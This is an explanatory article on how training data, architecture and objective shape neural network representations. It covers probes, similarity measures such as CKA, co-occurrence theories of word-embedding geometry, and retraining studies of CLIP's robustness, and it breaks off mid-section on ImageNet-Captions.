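# How training data shapes the representations that neural networks learn

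## What it means for training data to determine a representation

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error. To get from an input to an answer, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The vector of activations for an input is the network's representation of that input. Two photographs of lions usually get similar vectors, while a photograph of a bus gets a rather different one. Much of what the network can do after training, from sorting new images to answering questions about a text, depends on which inputs have similar representations.

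Researchers disagree about where this arrangement comes from. The training data is the most obvious source, but the network's design, training objective and size could also affect it. The answer matters for practical decisions, such as whether someone who wants an image model to ignore backgrounds should collect different photographs or build a different network.

### An image and a sentence

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier. It takes a photograph as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Its last block of layers outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the grid gives a vector of 2,048 numbers that can serve as the representation of the photograph. The network's architecture, or fixed design, is convolutional, meaning that the same small filters slide over every part of the image. Its objective, the quantity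 that training optimises, is how well it predicts the right label among the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

RoBERTa-large is a language model trained to fill in hidden words in text. Its architecture is a transformer, in which the vector for each word draws on the vectors of the words around it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used RoBERTa to get representations of colour words. They put each word into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", and joined the activations of the last four layers end to end. They then averaged these vectors over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sentence and over the three sentences, which gave 4,096 numbers per colour. The distance between two such vectors measured how differently the model represents the two words. Because RoBERTa was trained only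 on text, these distances were not learned from images of the colours.

One formula covers both cases. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, write training as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\in D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(f_\theta(z)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of inputs $z$ and targets $y$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective, $f_\theta$ computes the representation, and $h_\theta$ is a small final module that turns the representation into an answer. The architecture determines which functions $f$ and $h$ the weights $\theta$ can express.

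The formula omits inductive bias, the learner's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Many settings of the weights may fit the same data, and which one a network ends up with depends on this bias, which comes partly from the architecture and partly from the training procedure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists five parts of a learning condition: data distribution, sample size, model class, objective and training procedure. Labels are hard to place in such a list because they belong to the dataset, but changing them changes what the objective rewards.

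### Four ways to change a dataset

Saying that "the data" determines a representation is too vague, because a dataset can change in several ways. For example, Li and colleagues built a set of images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. Deleting every triangle would change the kinds of example in the set. Keeping the triangles but making them a hundred times rarer than circles would change how often each kind occurs. Pairing most triangles with red, while keeping the same number of triangles and of red images, would change only which features occur together. Removing nine in ten images at random would leave all of this roughly as it was and change only the number of examples. Here, "training distribution" covers the first three changes but not the last.

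Co-occurrence is the least visible of these properties, but it is easy to count. Huh and colleagues counted it for colours in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by sampling 300,000 pixel colours and recording which ones lay within four pixels of each other. The equivalent in text is counting how often "Paris" and "France" appear in the same passage.

In practice, changing a dataset usually changes more than one of its properties. For example, adding a million pencil sketches to a collection of photographs introduces a new kind of image, reduces the share of every existing kind, pairs dogs with pencil lines for the first time, and makes the dataset larger. Keeping the size fixed would require removing photographs, which also changes the data.

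### Reading a representation with a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest way to find out what a vector of 2,048 numbers contains. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a network and trained a classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ on the activations $h$ of one layer. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, and the softmax turns the scores $Wh+b$ into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one place without changing the network. The same method works on text. *LPASS* (2025) describes probes that take a language model's activations after each layer and predict properties such as how many lines a piece of code has.

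On ResNet-50, a probe at the input got 99% of ImageNet validation images wrong. After the first block in their series the error was 94%, and after the last it was 31%. Later layers contain no extra information about the label, since each layer computes its output from the one before; they only make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. (Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, so the early probes had 256 numbers to work with and the last ones 2,048. The error barely moved at two of the three places where that count doubled, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.)

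They also probed a small network for handwritten digits that had random weights and no training. The probe's test error fell from 8% on the input to 2% in later layers, so the architecture alone had made the digits easier to separate. A good probe score is therefore evidence about training data only when an untrained copy of the same network does clearly worse.

### Comparing two networks

A probe needs a list of things to look for. To compare two representations wholesale, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and stack the vectors as the rows of two matrices, $A$ and $B$. The two may have different widths, and the seventh column of $A$ has nothing to do with the seventh column of $B$, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got round this by comparing inputs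 with inputs. First subtract from each column its mean. Then $AA^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of how similar every input is to every other according to the first network, and $BB^\top$ is the same table for the second. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far the two tables agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

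where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching it in one direction does not, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it so. They proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear map cannot tell apart any two representations with as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. They also trained ten copies of one small network from different random starts and tried to match each layer to its counterpart. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the methods based on canonical correlation.

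The mutual nearest-neighbour score throws away more. For each input, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, count how many the two lists share, divide by $k$, and average over the inputs. Suppose two imaginary networks place five pictures on a line. Network A puts the cat at 0, the lion at 1, the dog at 3, the bus at 7 and the truck at 8. Network B puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the lion at 4, the truck at 6 and the bus at 9. With $k = 2$:

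| Picture | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | lion, dog | dog, lion | 2 |
| lion | cat, dog | truck, dog | 1 |
| dog | lion, cat | cat, lion | 2 |
| bus | truck, dog | truck, lion | 1 |
| truck | bus, dog | lion, bus | 1 |

The lists share 7 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.7. CKA for the same positions is 0.64. A third network agrees with A about the animals but puts the bus at 40 and the truck at 70. Every picture keeps its two nearest neighbours, so the score against A is 1, while CKA is 0.87 because the distances have changed. Huh and colleagues preferred the neighbour score partly for this reason, arguing that exactly how far an orange is from Bill Gates may not matter much. Their early attempts with CKA had also shown only a very weak trend.

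Unrelated representations can score above zero on both measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that their neighbour score is $k/(n-1)$ on average. This is 0.5 for the five pictures, so 0.7 is only modestly above chance, and about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand images. For CKA, the chance level grows with the width of the network relative to the number of inputs. Many studies also compare all pairs of layers and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs. Width and depth are parts of the architecture, so two networks can get a high uncorrected score because of their dimensions. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which input goes with which and measuring the resulting score.

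*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can also underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, because it can be overly sensitive to differences in architecture.

### Why "data matters more than architecture" is an unfinished sentence

How much of the variation among networks' representations comes from data rather than architecture depends on how much each differs among the networks compared. Heritability works the same way. The share of variation in height that comes from genes depends on how much diets differ in the population, and if everyone ate the same food, diet would explain none of it. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models that had all trained on the same version of ImageNet, so data could not account for any variation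 among them. Li and colleagues gave both networks in every pair the same architecture, which ruled out architecture as a cause of their differences. Both designs suit the questions they were built for, but neither can show whether data or architecture matters more.

How far training data determines a representation depends as much on which property of the representation is measured as on the range of datasets compared. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The early layers were similar whichever dataset a network was trained on, but the later layers differed, and untrained networks resembled neither group. Both datasets consist of small everyday photographs, so a comparison with X-ray images might have given a different result.

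The choice of similarity measure affects the result even when the networks and data are fixed. Wu and colleagues grouped models into families by architecture and training method, then measured how distinct the families were by dividing the gap between average similarity within and across families by the spread of the scores. The result was 3.91 under CKA and 1.02 under SVCCA, a method that looks for shared linear directions and ignores most of the geometry. Architecture and training method therefore look nearly four times as important under CKA. The two measures agreed better on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that the networks clustered by architecture under both measures on each of three tasks.

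Changes to architecture and changes to data also have no common unit, so we can't say that swapping a convolutional network for a transformer is as large a change as removing half the photographs. A claim can be checked only if it specifies the datasets, the architectures and the property being measured. That property could be a probe's accuracy, a CKA score, or a measure of the model's behaviour such as effective robustness (accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicts).

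### What each kind of study can show

A derivation starts from assumptions about the data, the objective and the network, and proves what representation training must produce. Only a derivation can explain why a particular statistic of the data should matter, but its result is guaranteed only where the assumptions hold. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it using only linear maps, and proved that whether distances agree from run to run depends on the training procedure. They also studied a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which training pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. They proved that two such learners with different objectives produce the same order of distances but not the same distances. Their experiments on these two models matched the main predictions, but several of those predictions failed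 in trained networks that did not meet the assumptions.

A retraining experiment changes one factor, trains again and compares the results. It gives the best grounds for a causal claim, provided that the researcher repeats it with several random starts and that only one factor really did change. Li and colleagues had trouble meeting the second condition when they tested whether networks with more similar tasks learn more similar representations. They varied the number of image classes that two networks had in common, but networks that shared more classes also shared more images, and this confound could have produced the effect instead. To remove it, they used the set of shapes, digits and colours, where both networks get identical images and only the labels differ. In this set, however, the tasks become finer as they become more alike: at the lowest overlap one network sorts 8 shapes and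 the other 10 digits, while at the highest both sort 800 combinations. Retraining large models is also expensive, so experiments like this mostly use small networks. They show that a change in data can have an effect, which is weaker than showing that it did have that effect in a particular large model.

Researchers can study large models by comparing finished ones. They take networks that others have trained and match them on as many factors as possible, as Wu and colleagues did by including only models trained on the same dataset. Without matching, the factors vary together. Among the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues collected for a different purpose, the 17 transformers had been trained with methods such as CLIP (which matches images to captions) or on a large version of ImageNet, while 49 small ResNets had been trained on a mixture of realistic and synthetic image sets. A comparison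 of these two groups could not separate the effect of architecture from that of the dataset. Researchers can also match only the factors that developers recorded and that they themselves thought to match. Models with different training objectives usually also differ in image distortions and training length, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the objective alone.

The last design needs only one model, provided its training corpus is open to inspection. The researcher counts something in the corpus, such as how often a country and its capital appear together, and checks whether the count predicts some property of the model's representations. This works at full scale and tests the exact statistic specified by a theory. The corpus existed before the model, so the representations cannot have influenced the counts, but a third factor can still affect both. Countries that often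 appear with their capitals also tend to be famous, to be mentioned often and to appear in many kinds of text, and any of these could shape the representation even if the pairing has no effect. Comparing pairs whose names are equally common but which appear together at different rates rules out some of these alternatives. Ruling out the rest would require a second model, trained on a corpus with the pairings changed.

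## How theory derives the geometry of representations from data statistics

Word embeddings, the simplest kind of language model, give each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. The best-known program for producing them is word2vec. A derivation that starts from the text and ends with the vectors explains why counts of words appearing together should shape a representation. It predicts shapes that researchers also find inside transformers.

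### From a corpus to word vectors

The first step is to count how often words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did this for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia (2.72 billion words after cleaning). Each time word $j$ appeared within 16 words of word $i$, on either side, they added to entry $(i,j)$ of a table, adding more for nearer words. Dividing each entry by the table's total gives $P_{ij}$, the share of all counted pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$. Summing $P_{ij}$ over $j$ gives $P_i$, the overall share of word $i$.

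Common words appear near almost everything, so the raw table mostly reflects how common the words are. If two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The second step therefore compares the two:

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Suppose two words each have a share of 0.01, so the pair would have a share of 0.0001 by chance, but its measured share is 0.0003. The entry is then 0.0002/0.0002 = 1. An entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as expected by chance and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs, and it cannot exceed 2. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the older measure $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, is 1.10 for the pair in this example. The two measures are close unless the association is very strong.

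The third step finds the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector assigns one number to every word in such a way that multiplying by the table only rescales the whole list, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the patterns that account for most of the associations in the table. In the last step, the embedding keeps the $d$ strongest patterns. Coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is the word's number in pattern $\mu$, times the square root of the eigenvalue's size:

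$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_{\mu\mu}|}$$

The square root makes the inner product of two word vectors match the table's entry for those words. The match is exact if no eigenvalue is negative and $d$ is large enough to keep every eigenvalue.

Word2vec reads through the text and moves vectors together or apart without ever building this table, so the link between the two needs a proof. According to *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020), Levy and Goldberg showed that, given enough dimensions, word2vec's objective amounts to factorising the PMI table shifted by a constant. The paper adds that when the vectors are small, the objective is close to an ordinary eigenvector problem. Later work, on which Karkada and colleagues build, found that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to gradient descent on the squared difference between $WW^\top$ and $M^\star$. In that simplified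 problem, the data and the choice of $d$ determine the result up to a rotation.

### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year, so January and December are neighbours. Let it be 4 for a month with itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for months two apart and 0 for months further apart. These units are arbitrary, since real association values never exceed 2.

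Put January at 0° and each later month 30° further round, and give each month the cosine of its angle. January gets 1, February 0.866, March 0.5, April 0 and December 0.866. February's row of the table takes 4 times its own value, 2 times its neighbours' and 1 times the next ones':

$$4(0.866) + 2(1 + 0.5) + (0.866 + 0) = 7.33$$

This is 8.46 times February's own 0.866. Every other month gives the same factor, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8.46. The sine is another with the same eigenvalue, because sliding the calendar by three months turns one into the other and leaves the table as it was. For a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year, the eigenvalue is $4 + 4\cos(30°k) + 2\cos(60°k)$:

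| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.46 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |

The constant vector has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every month the same coordinate, and subtracting the average vector removes it. The next two coordinates are a cosine and a sine of the month's angle. Plotted against each other, they place the twelve months in order on a circle of radius $\sqrt{8.46/6} \approx 1.19$. This pair accounts for 45% of the remaining variance. The next pair completes two cycles per year and bends the circle out of its plane.

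Any table whose entries depend only on circular distance has these same sine and cosine eigenvectors. The particular numbers 4, 2 and 1 affect only how large each wave is. If association falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave is the largest, and a plot of the top two directions shows a circle.

### Symmetry in real text

Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. Shifting both words by the same amount along a calendar, timeline or map leaves their association unchanged. In Wikipedia, the measured association between months depends mainly on the gap between them and falls off roughly exponentially. They derived the exact size of each wave for this fall-off. They also solved the case of a line with two ends, such as the years of history, where the theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

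The predictions matched word embeddings well. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve, except for kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the symmetry breaks. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues modelled association as depending only on the distance between the states' centres, with two parameters chosen by eye, and the strongest patterns were again slow waves across the map. The theory also explains the earlier finding that a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a language model's activations. Position on a line is a sum of waves, so a probe can approximate it with a weighted sum of the first few coordinates. The proven bound on the probe's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of coordinates for years, and shrinks more slowly for places on a map.

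Karkada and colleagues computed their word vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, so agreement with the theory confirms that Wikipedia has the assumed symmetry but doesn't test whether training finds those eigenvectors. Their test in a transformer is more demanding. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the activations at the last token. The months formed a loop and the years an open curve, much as predicted. But the word counts came from Wikipedia, and nobody retrained Gemma on text without the symmetry, so the test shows only that the finished model resembles the theory's predictions.

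### Why the circle survives deletion

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle, in the right order, after they removed the information about how often months appear together. They set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia co-occurrence table to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors.

Other words in the vocabulary also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while the reverse is true of "beach". In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, the probability of each seasonal word peaks at a particular time of year $t_i$. The association between any two seasonal words then depends only on the gap between their dates, just as for the months, but the table of associations now covers $N$ words instead of twelve. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion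 to $N$. Deleting the associations between months changes only 144 entries however large $N$ is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

A smaller experiment supports this. It used a table with only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and the months still came out in order. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, replaced the seasonal words, the months no longer came out in order.

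The result also depends on the limited number of dimensions. In the idealised theory, an embedding with enough dimensions reproduces every entry of the table, including the deleted ones. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors can keep only the patterns that many words share. Karkada and colleagues deleted entries from the table rather than removing sentences, which would also have changed how often months appear near other words. Even so, the result reveals a confound in any study that counts pairs in a corpus, because many other words carry the same information as the pair.

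### Attributes and taxonomies

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski et al., 2025) models each word as a set of binary attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. Sharing an attribute makes two words more likely to appear together, and the effects of different attributes multiply. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute, so each attribute gets its own axis. "King" and "queen" differ only along the gender axis, as do "man" and "woman", so subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

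Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the method to "is-a" relations, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". They measured distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, by counting steps along its branches. Average association in Wikipedia-style counts fell roughly exponentially with this distance. For one taxonomy of organisms, they fitted $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$.

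The top seven words of that taxonomy are "organism", "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". With the fitted curve, the strongest eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 3.47 and the same sign for all seven words. The next has an eigenvalue of 2.71 and is positive for the three plant words, negative for the three animal words and zero for "organism". The next two each have an eigenvalue of 1.80, with one separating "flower" from "tree" and the other "bird" from "fish". Broader splits have larger eigenvalues because they involve more words. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds in any full binary tree where association is positive and falls with distance.

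They then tested the theory on many subtrees of 15 words each, measuring how much the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted space. Both word2vec-style vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B (the vectors it uses to score each possible next token) matched the theory much better than they did with shuffled labels. As in the months study, the word2vec-style vectors were computed directly from the table's eigenvectors.

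Park and colleagues found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly at right angles to the vector of the general concept. They explained this by its function, since a model should be able to change a concept from bird to fish without changing how strongly it counts as an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same angles from the fitted curve alone, so the right angles aren't evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. They also write that function does not drive the organisation, but their comparison can't support this, because both explanations predict the same angles and measuring those angles in one trained model can't tell the explanations apart.

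### Straight lines from next-token prediction

Language models such as LLaMA-2 learn to predict the next token, and they never see a table of co-occurrences. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why such models also represent concepts as directions. In their model, every token stands for a combination of binary concepts, and the context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. The network gives the context a vector $f$ and each token a vector $g$, and the probability of a token is proportional to $\exp(f\cdot g)$. The log-odds between two tokens are then

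$$\ln\frac{\hat p(\text{queen})}{\hat p(\text{king})} = f\cdot\big(g_{\text{queen}}-g_{\text{king}}\big)$$

Suppose that gender is independent of every other concept in the training data. Then, in any context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "woman" against "man". If a network has learned these odds, the vector differences "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" have the same inner product with every such context vector. The two differences must therefore agree, at least in the directions that those contexts span. By this argument, the match comes from the training distribution. But real concepts are rarely independent, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call matching log-odds a strong condition.

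Their second argument does not need it. Some contexts settle gender, so the correct probability of the word of the wrong gender is zero. The exponential formula approaches zero only as an inner product goes to minus infinity, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors, and the direction in which they grow is what matters. The problem is the same as training a linear classifier on two separable groups, where gradient descent is known to approach the direction with the widest margin. This direction depends only on the context vectors, so it is the same for king and queen as for man and woman. Jiang and colleagues proved this first with the context vectors held fixed, then with both kinds of vector trained together from starting values at right angles and of equal length.

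In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel, so the concepts did not have to be independent. In LLaMA-2, the average shift from French to Spanish sentences aligned more closely with related word pairs than with unrelated ones, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations. On this account, the data determines which contrasts a model has to represent, while the objective and gradient descent make the difference vectors for each contrast parallel. The theorems do not include a threshold for how often a pair must appear before this happens, but other researchers have measured one in real corpora.

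### How far the outputs pin down the representation

Two networks trained on the same data should approach the same output probabilities. Identifiability theory studies when matching probabilities also require matching representations. If two networks that use the formula $\exp(f\cdot g)$ give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then one network's representation is an invertible linear map of the other's. Such a map can squash a circle into an ellipse, so identical outputs do not fix the distances between representations. The same ambiguity appears in the derivation for word2vec, which in its usual form learns two vectors per word. The table determines the word vectors only up to a linear map, and Karkada and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by assuming a particular random initialization.

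Real networks never agree exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that near agreement between two networks' outputs guarantees almost nothing about how similar their representations are. They measured the gap between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and gives little weight to outcomes that both networks rate as very unlikely. In their counterexample, one network's label vectors are arranged around a circle, and the representation of each image lies close to the vector for its label. A second network is built the same way but with the labels in a different order. As the label vectors get longer, both networks assign almost all the probability to the correct label, and they differ only in how they divide the rest among the wrong labels.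 When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that are linear maps of each other, stayed at about 0.001.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained the same classifier on CIFAR-10, with a representation of only two numbers per image. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Architecture and data were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference.

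The KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were far from nearly equal, and the experiment shows only that similar *performance* does not ensure similar representations. Only the theorem and the constructed networks show this for similar outputs. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, because the clusters have to sit around a ring, where every class must have neighbors. At ordinary widths, the ten retrained networks of Kornblith and colleagues were similar enough for CKA to match their layers almost perfectly. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks learned more similar representations on a synthetic task. They defined a distance between outputs that gives weight to unlikely labels, and proved that a small distance does guarantee similar representations. Their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

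### From word vectors to transformers

The largest assumption in the co-occurrence derivations is that each word has one vector. "May" is both a month and a verb, and its Wikipedia vector is so far out of place that Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the circle's axes. In Gemma, "May" on its own is also out of place, but when it follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. This correction depends on the rest of the sentence, so a table of word pairs cannot capture it.

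Other assumptions are approximations even for word embeddings. The simple version of the theory has no negative eigenvalues, while the Wikipedia table has about as many negative ones as positive. Karkada and colleagues showed that the shapes still appear despite this, but their predictions usually get the absolute size of the waves wrong. Nava and Wyart assume a tidy binary tree and words with a single sense. In their proofs, Jiang and colleagues give every possible context its own freely adjustable vector, whereas a transformer has to compute all of these vectors with the same weights, and the gradient-descent proofs cover only one part of the training problem.

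In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged how much attention each common token gives to each other one (how heavily it draws on the other's vector) and used these averages to predict the token's mean representation at every layer. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen-3-14B, the predictions were better than when they replaced average attention with co-occurrence counts, though the counts came closest among the substitutes they tried. They conclude that co-occurrence alone can't accurately describe the geometry. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the attention averages come from inside the trained model and the counts do not. Attention patterns are also learned from data, so the result is more informative about how data shapes the geometry than about how much the data matters.

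They also studied three models of up to 12 billion parameters from the Pythia family, which has public snapshots from throughout training. Early in training, replacing every attention head with its average left the loss on real text unchanged. The losses with and without this replacement began to diverge at about the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same prompt, and the gap then widened. Theories built on average word statistics should therefore fit a model early in training better than a fully trained one.

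## Retraining experiments on why CLIP models are robust

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in its data, objective and size. OpenAI trained it on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. One network turns each image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and a contrastive loss pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model does not train on labelled images for the task.

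CLIP models lose unusually little accuracy on new test images. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, collected by closely following the original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on the new one, while CLIP models lose about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI had already found that architecture and model size made no difference to CLIP's robustness.

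### Separating robustness from accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) assessed robustness by whether a model does better on a shifted test than expected from its accuracy on the standard one. They argued against ranking models by shifted accuracy alone, using the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They considered the first more robust because, although the second is more accurate on both tests, it loses almost three times as much accuracy.

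They took 78 ordinary ImageNet models and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on the shifted set, after applying the logit transformation $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The models fell close to a straight line, and for ImageNetV2 the fit was nearly perfect. The line gives a predicted accuracy $\beta$ for any standard accuracy, and effective robustness is what the model achieves beyond it:

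$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

If a model gets 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted set, where the line predicts 63%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Before CLIP, almost no method moved models off this line. Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, only training on much more varied data helped across several shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

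### Why a random subset leaves effective robustness unchanged

Taori and colleagues also retrained classifiers on parts of ImageNet, keeping as few as one image in 32, or only 125 of the thousand classes. Accuracy fell on both tests, but the models stayed on the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same with random subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 1% to 80% of the images. Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the length of training also moved models along the line.

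Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier chooses a direction $\theta$ and checks which side of the origin a point falls on. Its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

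where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the test data shift. The distance of the centres from the origin is multiplied by $\alpha$, the spread is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the centres also move in some random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any $\theta$ chosen beforehand, so this last movement hardly matters. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

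The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ depends on the shift and not on the classifier. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% under the shift, and one with 75% falls to about 68%. Training on fewer images gives a worse $\theta$, which lowers accuracy both before and after the shift. Images from a different source may carry information about the direction of the shift. In that case, $\theta$ is no longer independent of that direction, and the classifier can land above the line.

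The pattern does not hold for every shift. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% standard accuracy whose accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. The ImageNet shifts that matter for CLIP are mostly well behaved. (ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong, is not, and Fang and colleagues left it out of some comparisons.)

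Fang and colleagues relied on these subsampling results to rule out training-set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness. This was a big extrapolation, because the subsets were smaller than ImageNet's 1.2 million images and CLIP was trained on 400 million. Taori's group had warned that size might matter only beyond some threshold. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) later provided better evidence by comparing already trained CLIP models. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, followed the same robustness trends.

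### The same images with captions or labels

Testing the effect of captions requires images that have both a caption and a class label. ImageNet had only labels, but many of its images came from the photo site Flickr, and an old release listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags. They kept only images in the standard ImageNet training set and removed offensive text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images with their text. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images.

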